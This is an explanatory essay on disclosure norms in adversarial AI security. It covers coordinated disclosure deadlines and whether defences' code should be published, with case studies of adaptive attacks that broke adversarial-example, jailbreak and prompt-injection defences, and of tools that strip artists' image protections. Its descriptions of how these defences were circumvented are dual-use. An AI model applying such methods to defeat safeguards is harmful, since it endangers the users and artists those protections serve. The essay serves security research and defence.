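# Disclosure norms in adversarial AI security research: publishing defences, publishing attacks, and speaking about broken work

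## How computer security came to disclose flaws, and what AI research took over

Adversarial AI security research studies how people can deliberately make AI systems fail, and methods that might prevent it. Disclosure norms are the customs, written and unwritten, about what researchers make public and when. They cover both the code for a defence and the attack that breaks it. Most of these customs came from computer security, where researchers and software companies had argued for decades about who should hear of a flaw first. AI researchers did not adopt them all at once. In *Why I attack*, Nicholas Carlini (2024) recalled that when he moved from ordinary software to machine learning in 2018, he found a field with no disclosure policies.

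### An example: a classifier for road signs

An image classifier is a neural network that has learned from labelled photographs to turn pixel values into a label, such as "stop" for a photograph of a stop sign. Suppose someone changes each pixel of that photograph by a few levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255, too little for a person to notice, and the classifier outputs "speed limit". The altered photograph is an adversarial example, and the small change is the perturbation. An attacker with access to the model can search for adversarial examples systematically. The attacker computes how the model's error would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker (the gradient), adjusts all the pixels to increase the error, and repeats.

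A defence is a method meant to make an AI system, or data exposed to one, resist a stated kind of attack. The operator of the classifier might blur every photograph slightly before classifying it, to try to remove the perturbation. Other defences protect data from AI systems. For instance, an artist may add a perturbation to a picture before posting it, to spoil it as training material.

Whether the blur works depends on the threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, can do and wants. Suppose the attacker knows everything about the classifier, including the blur, can change each pixel by at most 8 levels, and wants any wrong label. Let $f$ be the whole system, $x$ a photograph, $y$ its correct label and $\delta$ the perturbation. The defender then claims that for most photographs, no $\delta$ satisfies both $|\delta_i| \le 8$ at every pixel $i$ and $f(x+\delta) \ne y$.

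Nobody can try every $\delta$, so researchers run particular attacks and report robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. This figure is only an upper limit, because a better attack could lower it. For example, using invented numbers, an off-the-shelf attack might leave the blurred classifier at 80%. An adaptive attack, designed for this particular defence with knowledge of how it works, would search for perturbations that survive blurring and might leave it at 5%. Sometimes the gap comes from gradient masking, in which a defence disrupts the signal that standard attacks follow but leaves the model vulnerable. Carlini thinks that security has no single benchmark and that only an attack built for the defence in question counts. If that is right, whoever controls access to the details of a defence partly controls how well anyone else can test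 it.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

The assumption that the attacker knows the design is much older than computers. In January 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for an army's cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*. The second was that the system must not require secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. This requirement covered the material part of the system (its tables, dictionaries and machines) but expressly not the key, the short piece of information that correspondents share and can change at will. Kerckhoffs reasoned that an army that issued a secret codebook to many officers risked losing it in any battle, even if no one turned traitor, so in practice only commanders-in-chief could use one. He wanted the French war ministry to accept only a method that its military schools could teach openly and that neighbouring countries could copy.

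The same article makes an early argument for publishing attacks. Kerckhoffs promised readers a new way to break the most widely used ciphers that switch alphabets within a message. He argued that exposing the weakness of the army's systems was not the act of a bad citizen, because foreign enemies could easily exploit that weakness.

The rule is sometimes quoted too broadly. It requires designers to assume that the enemy has the design and to keep only the key secret. It doesn't require them to publish the design, although Kerckhoffs favoured open teaching, and it doesn't imply that hiding a design is useless. CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a post from Princeton University's technology policy centre, interprets the principle as advice to be careful about which secrets one relies on. Keys make better secrets than algorithms partly because people can use different keys in different places,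 which limits the damage from losing one. The post also discusses the argument that hiding a design helps little when an attacker can easily probe the system to learn how it works, but helps more when probing is difficult or impossible.

How much a secret design adds to security remains disputed. Schneier (2004), in *The Non-Security of Secrecy*, argued that secrecy usually adds only a false sense of security. CERIAS, Purdue University's centre for information security, published a post with a more favourable view, that security through obscurity (relying on keeping a system's design secret) works in many cases but should not be a vendor's primary protection. In a 2008 comment on that post, Ed Felten drew the distinction that seems most useful here. A defender can calculate the odds that an attacker will guess a random key, but not the odds that someone will work out a design. Keeping the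 design secret may well make an attack harder, but the defender cannot know by how much.

The principle is awkward to apply to the road-sign classifier because the blur has no key. The operator could add a rough equivalent by varying the blur at random, but many AI defences contain nothing that an owner could replace after a leak. Anyone who can submit photographs freely can also keep probing the system.

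### From private reports to the 90-day deadline

In software, the argument was about flaws that only the vendor could repair. Early on, researchers who found a flaw usually told the vendor privately and waited, and a vendor who believed nobody else knew had little reason to hurry. Public mailing lists, the best known being Bugtraq (founded in 1993), gave frustrated researchers a way to publish a flaw immediately to everyone, which is called full disclosure. Full disclosure lets users protect themselves and shames the vendor into acting, but criminals learn of the flaw at the same time as users. CERIAS's post sided with the critics of full disclosure, arguing that people who publish flaws and exploits to force fixes often damage the security of the population at large.

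Coordinated disclosure is the compromise, in which the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw, then publishes after a fix or a deadline. It is also called responsible disclosure, a name that implies other approaches are irresponsible. In an older version, there was no deadline and the vendor chose the publication date. Google's researchers worked that way for over a decade before the company set up Project Zero, a team that looks for serious flaws in Google's software and other companies'. Project Zero (2019) described the results as unimpressive because many fixes took more than six months and some never came. The team therefore gave vendors 90 days, after which it would publish with or without a patch.

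Project Zero's record suggests that deadlines make vendors patch faster. By 29 July 2025 the team had counted 2,131 flaws under the 90-day rule and published 95 of them before users could get a patch, so vendors had delivered a patch in time in 95.5% of cases. One vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years. These are Project Zero's own figures, though, and the team acknowledges that some vendors moved its reports ahead of other people's. Some of the gain may therefore have come from delaying fixes for flaws that others reported. Vendors may also take a lone researcher's deadline less seriously than Google's.

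Project Zero argued that publishing a few unfixed flaws neither helped nor hindered attackers in the short term, because a typical report covered only one link in a chain of exploits, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could have found another flaw. The argument was reasonable when turning a report into an attack took weeks of expert labour, but language models have since reduced that labour.

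Project Zero has changed its disclosure rule repeatedly. After the team exposed Apple and Microsoft flaws whose deadlines had run out, Google added a 14-day grace period for vendors with a patch already scheduled (MacRumors, *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy*, 2015). In 2020 the team tried publishing on day 90 even when the fix came early. It replaced that policy with "90+30", which gave users 30 more days to install the patch before technical details came out, provided the vendor had met the deadline (Willis, 2021). Under a later trial, the team announces within a week that it has reported a flaw, without describing the flaw (Willis, 2025). The trial is aimed at companies that build on someone else's code and are slow to pass fixes on.

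Project Zero last revised its policy on 13 November 2026. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that it would publish flaws 90 days after reporting them, fixed or not, with no grace period and no extra time for users to install the patch. The limit drops to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. A few exceptions remain, chiefly for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Silvanovich argues that AI tools help attackers find flaws faster, make it more likely that several people find the same one, and let attackers work back from a patch to the flaw almost immediately, so withholding details for a month after the patch protects nobody.

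Each step has decent evidence behind it. Google's *Expanding Transparency* puts duplicate reports to the company's bug bounty at 15 times the 2023 level, though some of that growth must come from more people sending more reports. The individual cases in The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* are harder to explain away. The security analyst Himanshu Anand reported a flaw in an online shop and learned that ten others had reported the same one within six weeks. Anand also used a language model to turn a public patch for React, a widely used web framework, into a working exploit in half an hour. Another researcher agreed with Linux distributors to keep a flaw in the operating system's core secret for five days, but third parties who had independently found the same class of flaw published within hours.

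Vendors disputed the pace more than the danger. Silvanovich relayed their concerns that an immediate cut would expose unfixed flaws to attackers, push Project Zero's reports ahead of more severe ones, and lead vendors who could not meet the deadline to stop trying. These concerns led to the gradual schedule. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, Marcus Hutchins, an outside researcher, predicted that software maintainers would burn out and give up. Google has also struggled to meet the deadlines. On 3 November, Project Zero's public log, *Reporting Transparency*, listed six flaws reported in 2026 that remained unfixed past their deadline, five of them in Google's own Pixel and Android products.

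AI companies now find large numbers of flaws in other people's software, but they have not settled on one deadline for disclosing them. From January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days for severe flaws and 45 for the rest, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. Silvanovich rejects setting deadlines by severity, on the grounds that a flaw's severity has no bearing on how likely attackers are to find it. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) leaves the company's disclosure timelines open-ended by default.

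### Ethical attackers

An ethical attacker is a researcher who attacks systems in good faith in order to report what fails. Ethical attackers may use the same techniques as criminals, but they demonstrate a flaw without exploiting it for gain, and they report it to people who can use the finding to protect someone. Their conduct sets them apart, and motive is a poor test. Carlini says openly that puzzles attract him more than any drive to do good. Yet as a first-year student at Berkeley, he found a way to alter other students' enrolment, realised that everyone who had built the system had left, and kept quiet for four years because students could not stop using it and publicity would only have helped vandals.

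A penetration tester works for a client, who names the systems, authorises the attack and receives the report. An ethical attacker often has no client and decides alone what to target and whether to disclose any flaws publicly, which brings both freedom and legal risk. Some companies build this distinction into their rules. Anthropic runs a programme that gives vetted security workers fewer blocks when they use its Claude models. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), the programme's tier for simulated attacks covers only systems that the tester has authority to assess. Individual researchers cannot join that tier, though those with a record of reporting flaws may qualify for a more limited one.

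Much academic work on AI raises no question of permission, because researchers download a published model and attack it on their own computers, without entering anyone else's system.

### How flaws in AI differ from software bugs

Many AI flaws have no complete patch. A web developer who learns of a faulty input check can correct it on the server, which stops the attack for everyone. The road-sign classifier has no single faulty line to correct, because its weakness is spread over a great many learned numbers. Its owner can retrain it on adversarial examples, which helps against attacks like those in the training set but may do little against the next one. Released data is even harder to protect. Once an artist has posted a protected picture, or a hospital has released records under a new encryption scheme, other people hold copies that a later version of the defence can't reach. Some AI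 flaws can be patched, however. When Carlini and colleagues found that they could extract training data from ChatGPT, OpenAI could change the interface, so the researchers gave the company the same 90 days that a software vendor would get. One of the main disputes is how much the chance of a patch should determine when a researcher publishes.

One flaw also tends to affect many vendors' models. An adversarial example made for one classifier often misleads another company's classifier, because models trained on similar data learn similar patterns. Coordinated disclosure works best when one party is responsible for the fix. Project Zero reports a flaw to whoever must fix it and by default refuses to tell affected third parties, because it has seen wider disclosure lead to leaks and delay patches. Reporting a weakness shared by most image classifiers may mean telling dozens of companies and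 a vast number of people running downloaded copies. Carlini and colleagues faced this problem with data poisoning, the planting of harmful material in a model's training data. They warned the owners of the datasets they had shown to be vulnerable, who added integrity checks before the paper appeared, but nobody could fix poisoning in general. Computer security has had similar cases. Project Zero made a rare exception for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in processors from several makers, and extended its deadline to 216 days.

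In AI research, the system under attack is often a research paper with no users. By Carlini's account, hardly anyone was using machine-learning models in earnest in 2018, so delaying an attack would have protected no one. Carlini and colleagues told the researchers whose models they had broken, partly to catch mistakes in their own work, and then published. Waiting could even have done harm if somebody had adopted the broken defence in the meantime. Companies have since put models into products widely, and Carlini describes taking considerably more care over disclosure as a result. The hardest cases fall between a paper and a product, where a university group publishes a defence that members of the public download and rely on. There is no vendor behind the defence, and its users cannot recall what they have already posted.

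## The case for publishing a defence's code

An author who calls a defence robust is claiming that no attack within the threat model will succeed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes an asymmetry in which an attacker has to show only one way past a defence, while the defender must show that there is none. No number of failed attacks can prove the defender's claim. Advocates of open code conclude that a defence earns trust only after capable outsiders have tried hard to break it and failed, and that outsiders can't try properly without access to the defence itself.

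### Why a standard test is not enough

Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit, so a reported 80% means the true accuracy is at most 80%. The gap between the two depends on how good the attacks were.

Random trials do little to show whether a defence will withstand an attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, gives the example of a system that fails on one in a billion inputs. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker searches for one deliberately.

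A fixed battery of strong attacks is better but can still miss weaknesses. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, point out that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that happens to stop it. AutoAttack, an automated suite of attacks, had been run on four of the defences they studied, and it only partly succeeded against two that they broke completely by hand. A mathematical proof would rule out such misses, and some defences come with one, but these proofs generally cover a specific set of example inputs, not the ones a system will receive later.

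That leaves attacks designed for the particular defence, and its author is the obvious person to design them. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, explained why authors often do this badly. Someone who spends six months on a defence and then breaks it has nothing to publish. Carlini attributes the problem to limited time and little reason to spend it on strong attacks, not to cheating. Reviewers don't reliably catch the problem either. Each leading machine-learning conference was then receiving 50 to 100 defence papers, and too few reviewers knew how to attack one.

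### What a paper leaves out

Outsiders can rebuild a defence from its written description, and often have. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Code for seven of them was unavailable, even on request, so Carlini and Wagner had to write their own versions. For the 2018 study, Athalye's group spent five times as long re-implementing defences as attacking them.

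A re-implemented defence may still differ from the original. Conference papers are short, and Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position: Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility*, note that some details appear only in the code, which sometimes does something different from what the paper describes. They also report that a researcher named Raff tried to re-implement 255 machine-learning papers without looking at the authors' code. He succeeded with 63.5% of them, where success meant that at least three quarters of a paper's claims held up. The rate rose to 85% when the original authors helped. These were machine-learning papers in general, so the rate for defences could differ.

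If attackers break a re-implementation of a defence, its author can reply that they broke something else. For example, PixelDefend, one of the 2018 defences, uses a generative model to clean up each image before classifying it. Athalye's group substituted a newer version of that model because a trained copy was available. An author could question such a result in good faith, and only the original system could settle the question. In *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark for AI agents that attack defences, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) warn that they may have simplified some defences or chosen poor settings, so a successful attack there isn't conclusive.

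The 2019 guidelines therefore ask authors to release the source code and the trained model, meaning the numbers the network learned. This should be the same model that produced the paper's results, because many outsiders lack the resources to train their own and a different model makes comparisons inexact. The guidelines also ask for installation instructions that list every dependency, and a one-line script that runs the whole defence on a given input. Authors tend to write code that gets through their experiments quickly, but newcomers mostly need code that is simple and correct.

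A released model can be enough to overturn a result. Circuit Breakers is a defence against jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety rules. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes how two outsiders, Schwinn and Geisler, made three changes to the attack from the original evaluation and ran it on the two released Circuit Breakers models. The modified attack succeeded every time.

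A lot of released code is much less useful than this. While assembling their benchmark, Carlini, Rando and colleagues found 211 distinct defences with public code, but after a few hours' work on each they could run the code from only 46 papers. Most failures came from outdated libraries or missing instructions. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) cites a study of nearly 750 machine-learning papers at four security conferences. Of those papers, 40% came with code or other materials, and only 44% of those materials ran.

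### How gradient masking fools an honest author

Thermometer encoding, another of the 2018 defences, shows how a careful author can go wrong. Its inventors theorised that networks are easy to fool because they respond almost linearly, so many tiny pixel changes add up. To break the linearity, they replaced each pixel's brightness with a row of on/off values. On a ten-step scale from 0 to 1, a brightness of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros.

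A standard attack computes how the model's error would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. Raising a pixel's value from 0.66 to 0.67 changes none of the ten values, so the computed change is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Accuracy stays high under attack, as it would for a robust model. But harmful perturbations still exist within the allowed range, and the defence has only made them harder to find by this method.

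The inventors evaluated their defence seriously by the standards of the time. They knew that standard attacks wouldn't work on on/off values, so they designed one that would. When this attack could change each pixel by up to about 8 of 256 levels, the defence kept 50% accuracy on a standard set of small photographs. Accuracy rose to 80% when they combined the defence with adversarial training, which trains the model to classify adversarial examples correctly.

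Their paper had already reported that adversarial examples prepared on a different model reduced the 80% to 67%, so an attacker who couldn't see inside the defence did better than one who could. The full-access attack probably wasn't working properly, because an attacker with full access can always ignore the extra information and use the cruder method.

An outsider with a running copy can look for other signs of the same fault:

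- Taking many small steps should work at least as well as taking one big step.
- Random guessing shouldn't find adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack misses.
- Allowing larger perturbations should make the attack more successful, and with no limit at all it should always succeed.
- Doubling the number of steps shouldn't change the result much. If it does, the original attack stopped too early.

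An outsider who knows where the gradient signal disappears can see from the code which component to work around. Athalye's group replaced the on/off steps with a smooth approximation, but only when calculating which way to move the pixels. Accuracy under attack fell from 50% to 0% for thermometer encoding alone, and from 80% to 30% for thermometer encoding with adversarial training. Adversarial training alone kept 47%, so adding thermometer encoding had made the model weaker, because the combined model had been trained against a weak attack.

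Thermometer encoding wasn't among the 2018 defences with complete public code, so this example also shows that a careful outsider can break a defence without it. Athalye's group first reproduced the 80% figure with the inventors' own attack, so it is hard to argue that they broke a poor copy. With the original code and model, they could have skipped most of that work. Code also exposes mistakes that rebuilding a defence would not reveal. In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) reported such a bug in Sabre, a defence whose accuracy dropped to 0% after a change to one line of its evaluation code.

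### What happened when outsiders tested published defences

In their 2018 study, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access. They left out two defences with mathematical proofs and one that claimed protection only against attackers without access. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients, and of those, six failed completely and one failed partly.

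One of the six defences randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Its developers had tested it against attacks that accounted for a few of the possible random choices, and reported 32.8% accuracy under the strongest. They dismissed an attack over many more choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye's group reduced accuracy to zero with an attack that averaged over random choices. The two defences that survived both used adversarial training, and their developers had made more modest claims or tested them more thoroughly.

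By 2020 most authors were trying to break their own defences, but outside researchers could still weaken them. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences, and ten of the papers already included adaptive attacks. The code for all thirteen was public or available on request, and the group read it for ideas about where each defence might fail. They weakened every one. The table gives five examples, each showing results before and after the group's attack. The rows shouldn't be compared with each other because the allowed perturbation varies.

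| Defence | How it works | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All | Keeps only the largest signals in each layer | 50% | 0.16% |
| Ensemble Diversity | Combines models trained to differ from one another | 48% | 0% |
| Error Correcting Codes | Takes a vote among many two-way classifiers | 57% | 5% |
| Asymmetrical Adversarial Training | Adds detectors that reject suspicious inputs | 30% | 11% |
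| Mixup Inference | Averages predictions over blends with other images | 57% | 43.9% |

Ensemble Diversity shows that breaking a defence can take little ingenuity, since most of the drop in accuracy came from adjusting the settings of a standard attack. The paper's attacks had run for only ten small steps. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%, increasing the number of steps to 250 brought it to 10%, and repeating the attack three times brought it to 7%. An attack that didn't exist when the paper came out succeeded on the remaining images.

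Twelve of the thirteen teams confirmed the results, and the other didn't respond. Carlini was discouraged mainly by how familiar the failures were. Several defences masked gradients, although their papers had argued at length that they didn't.

The same thing then happened with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material a model reads, such as an email or a web page). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The success rate against MetaSecAlign, for instance, rose from 2% with a fixed set of attacks to 96% with the new ones. On a selected subset of cases, an automated attack succeeded 69% of the time, while participants in a red-teaming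 competition collectively succeeded in every case. Nasr and colleagues therefore ask academic authors to release their code and give people an easy way to interact with the defence.

I would put a lot of weight on the individual breaks, because anyone can check whether an adversarial example works. But Tramèr's group picked defences to illustrate different ideas, and Nasr's group picked them to cover different techniques, so we can't use either sample to estimate what share of all defences would fail. Carlini also co-wrote all three studies and the guidelines, so they aren't independent of each other.

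Work from 2026 broadly fits the pattern, with some encouraging exceptions. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed and adaptive attacks on each of several defences of a small language model. On average, the fixed attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time and the adaptive ones 41.8%. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups, and every one that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter that used ordinary software to check the model's replies leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

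Outside testing can support a defence as well as discredit it. Progent is an open-source defence that enforces fixed rules about which actions an AI agent may take. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested it with a model that its developers hadn't tried. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written specifically against it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. The researchers call this one small data point, from a weak model and a single hand-written attack.

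By autumn 2026, older fixed attacks no longer worked on leading models, and attacks collected from a public competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. In the most recent study, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) still succeeded with a stronger attacker, although they had switched off Gemini's protections outside the model. They also found that outsiders can't rerun most earlier adaptive attacks on new models, because the researchers who developed them kept the code private for fear of misuse. Access to a defence is less useful if every tester has to build an attacker from scratch.

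### Does releasing code give attackers a head start?

Keeping a defence's code private probably provides some protection. If rebuilding a defence takes five times as long as attacking it, the lack of code could slow a criminal down as much as it slowed Athalye's group.

For many academic defences, however, this objection conflicts with their authors' claims. Every defence in the 2018 and 2020 studies was supposed to withstand an attacker who knew how it worked, so publishing its code would do little harm unless that claim was false. Tramèr's group also believed that no deployed system relied on any of the thirteen defences it studied, so an attacker would have had no users to harm.

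A defence can still keep some secrets when its code is published. Under the 2019 guidelines, it can keep a secret that its owner can easily replace and that an attacker can't extract by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input qualify, but a fixed set of numbers added to every output doesn't, because an attacker could work it out by comparing the outputs with what the model should have produced.

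Nasr and colleagues' attack on MELON is the closest thing to a measurement of how much disclosure helps attackers. MELON runs a language model a second time with a hidden dummy task in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if the model tries to take the same actions both times. An attack designed without any knowledge of MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and one designed with full knowledge of the paper and the implementation succeeded 95% of the time. So disclosure helped, but MELON already failed most of the time without it. This was one defence on one model, and the test doesn't separate the effect of the code from that of the paper. More than 90% of attacks also succeeded against Model Armor, a proprietary Google detector. The rate was similar for two detectors whose designs were public, although the attackers could see Model Armor's confidence scores.

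Withholding code also slows down people trying to protect systems. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) found that 36% of sampled papers on the security of language systems had no usable public code. It warns that attackers may benefit while defenders are still re-implementing the work. The delay is arguably worse for defenders, since one determined attacker may be enough to cause harm, while each honest tester has to decide whether rebuilding the code is worth the effort. These arguments don't settle what to do about a defence that people already depend on and that its owner can't replace.

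### Do authors who share code get more criticism?

The objection that publishing code exposes a defence to criticism seems fair to me, because critics choose defences they can run. All thirteen defences in the 2020 study had code available, and Carlini, Rando and colleagues excluded any defence whose code they couldn't find or get working. A defence with missing or broken code would have escaped both studies. Withholding code doesn't guarantee that critics will leave a defence alone, as the seven teams in the 2017 study discovered, but it does make the defence harder to critique.

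Hicsonmez and colleagues found that, among papers accepted at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025, those with public code had on average more than twice as many citations as those without. They acknowledge that this is only a correlation. Better-resourced teams may both share more code and attract more readers, and citation counts include papers that cite a defence in order to break it. They also found that the share of papers with public code nevertheless fell at four of the five conferences between the last two editions studied. The sharpest fall was at ICCV, a computer-vision conference, from 48% in 2023 to 41% in 2025.

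No study seems to have compared defences with and without public code against attackers of equal skill and effort. In a crude count from the 2018 study, three of the four defences with complete public code failed and one held. Of the five without it, three failed completely, one failed partly and one held. Nine defences are far too few to detect a difference, and the attackers put in extra work to rebuild those without complete code. Still, the count suggests that publishing code wasn't what made these defences fail.

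## The case for keeping a defence's code private

The case for secrecy concerns defences that people already rely on. If a thief finds a way round a bank's fraud detector, customers can lose money the same day. Supporters of closed code argue that few outsiders will read the code to help, and that a criminal who can read it will find the weak spot sooner. The academic defences that Athalye's and Tramèr's groups broke had few users or none, so publishing the defences' code put hardly anyone at risk.

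Banks and email providers have long kept their detection rules private. A bank might block a card after a run of small test payments, but it won't publish how many trigger the block, because a thief who knew the number would stop one short. The thief can still find the number by trial and error, but each trial may use up a stolen card, and the bank can watch the trials and change the rule overnight. Secrecy suits fraud detection because the bank runs the detector on its own computers and can change the rule when it leaks.

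AI companies tend to describe their chatbots' filters in outline and keep the working details private, and they can change a filter without asking users to do anything. But keeping the code private isn't enough if the filter's output reveals too much. When Nasr and colleagues defeated Google's proprietary Model Armor, they could see its confidence scores. An attacker who can see a score knows after each attempt whether the last change helped, so hiding the scores may matter more than hiding the code.

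### Glaze: a published method in a closed program

Glaze is a free tool that a University of Chicago team released in March 2023. It protects artists against style mimicry, in which someone trains an image generator on an artist's pictures and uses it to make new ones in the same style. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) report in *Glaze* that a mimic needs as few as 20 pictures and less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card.

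The paper explains how the protection works. Glaze picks a style well away from the artist's own, such as a Van Gogh oil painting for someone who draws in charcoal, and makes a copy $x'$ of the picture $x$ in that style. It then looks for a small perturbation $\delta$ that makes the original resemble the restyled copy in the eyes of an image model:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathrm{Dist}\big(\Phi(x+\delta),\ \Phi(x')\big)\quad \text{subject to}\quad |\delta| < p$$

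Here $\Phi$ is the model's internal description of a picture, and $p$ limits how visible the change may be. A generator trained on pictures protected this way should learn the wrong style.

Shan and colleagues tested Glaze against several countermeasures, assuming that the mimic knew the algorithm and the image model behind it, and artists still rated the protection successful more than 85% of the time. The team nevertheless keeps the code and the exact settings of the released program private. According to the Glaze website, the tool is free but not open source "so as to raise the bar for adaptive attacks". The motive doesn't seem to be commercial, since the project has no business model and research grants pay for its servers.

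This position is more careful than plain security through obscurity. It is compatible with Kerckhoffs's principle because the team claims that Glaze holds up even against someone who knows the method, with closed code as an extra obstacle. According to the website, Glaze also changes each picture differently, so an attacker would have to work out the change afresh each time. This variation works roughly like a cipher's key, but it doesn't help against an attacker who can remove small perturbations of every kind without knowing what the change was.

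The team also vets the users of WebGlaze, a web version of Glaze for artists who lack a suitable computer. Any human artist who doesn't use generative AI can ask for a free invitation. The vetting does little to keep Glaze away from attackers, because anyone can download the desktop program and run it on as many pictures as they like. In practice, it reserves the team's paid servers for the people the project is meant to help.

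### What secrecy adds to the cost of an attack

A simple calculation shows when a higher bar keeps attackers out. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that finding a way round a defence takes $C$ hours, that the same method then works on $n$ targets, and that each target is worth $v$ hours of effort to the attacker. If using the method costs almost nothing, the attack is worthwhile when

$$n \times v > C$$

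A forger might be willing to spend up to 50 hours to copy one artist's style. If breaking the defence takes 20 hours with open code and 200 hours with closed code, the forger will go ahead only if the code is open, so keeping it private protects the artist completely from that forger.

If a forger wants to copy 1,000 artists who all use the same tool, closed code raises the time per artist from 1.2 minutes to 12 minutes, which is trivial next to 50 hours. With these numbers, secrecy deters only forgers with four targets or fewer. Even they will come back if somebody else does the 200 hours of work and posts the result as a ready-made tool. Mimics already share their work. Shan and colleagues describe a large online marketplace for customised image models, some trained on particular artists' pictures.

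Keeping a defence's code private still delays attackers. The extra 180 hours would take one person four and a half working weeks, and a fraud team could use that time to change its detector. Artists benefit less, because they can't change pictures that other people have already copied. Carlini points out that a mimic can download protected pictures, wait for someone to publish an attack, and then train on the pictures.

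The delay may still help artists. In Shan and colleagues' survey, more than 81% said their style had changed over their career, and half of those were less worried about someone stealing an outdated style. The Glaze team also presents the tool as protection until laws and regulations take effect. On that view, an attack that comes three years later does less damage than an immediate one, even if it eventually works on every picture.

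### Attacking Glaze without the code

Outsiders have tested Glaze's closed-code policy. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) studied Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They used the original code for Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, but Glaze had no public code and its developers said they were unable to share any, so the group worked from the Windows program alone. They could run a picture through the program and get a protected version, but they couldn't see how the program produced it.

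The group ran the program at its maximum protection setting on 18 pictures by each of ten artists. They trained an image generator on the protected pictures and asked people to compare its output with that of a generator trained on unprotected art. Simple image processing greatly weakened the protection.

Researchers can show that a protection program has failed without seeing its source code. If an image generator trained on protected pictures can imitate the artist, the protection has failed for those pictures and that version of the program. Anyone who doubts the result can download the same version and repeat the test.

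In early trials by Hönig and colleagues, Glaze did worse than its paper had reported, even before they tried to get round it. They could rule out having misused the tool because the Glaze team had shared one piece of code, the script it used to train the imitating model in its own tests. That script differed only in small ways from their own, which suggested that Glaze's protection depended on details of training that an artist can't control. With only the program, it would have been much harder to tell whether the defence was fragile or the test was faulty.

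The same problem arose with Glaze 2.0. Hönig and colleagues again had only the Windows program, with unknown settings, and tested their method on the work of one artist who had given permission. They could show that the method still worked on those pictures, but not what the new version had changed or why the change hadn't helped. If the method had failed, they would have learned even less, because someone with the code might still have found a better one.

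The same methods defeated Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, so Glaze's closed code gave it no obvious advantage in this study. But the study wasn't a fair test of secrecy, because closed code can only slow down attackers who would otherwise have read it, and the most successful methods didn't use any knowledge of how the tools worked.

Some later attacks haven't needed the code either. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that learns what a tool's perturbations look like and then removes them. According to the University of Cambridge, LightShed learned from publicly available examples and detected 99.98% of images protected by NightShade, a companion tool to Glaze. A developer can hide the code of such a tool but not its output, because the tool is meant for pictures that artists post online.

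Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, went further by giving ordinary image-editing models a plain instruction and no information about how the protection worked. This defeated protections in eight case studies covering six schemes, and outperformed specialised attacks in the four cases where they compared them. The group also tried to redesign two of the protections to withstand the attack, and failed. They favoured schemes with public code, so their results are weaker evidence about closed ones, but the attack would be no harder to try on a closed scheme.

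General attacks change the calculation above. If a general attack takes $G$ hours and a tailored one takes $C$, an attacker will choose the faster one and spend $\min(G, C)$ hours. Secrecy raises only $C$. If a general attack works in two hours (another invented figure), it makes no difference whether the tailored one takes 20 hours or 200. For perturbations on published images, this seems to me the most serious weakness in the case for secrecy.

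### Who bears the loss

When outsiders can't audit a tool properly, its users bear most of the risk. Someone who manages to mimic an artist despite the tool has no reason to tell the artist, so the developers may not hear of the failure until a researcher publishes it. By then the artist's pictures are already public.

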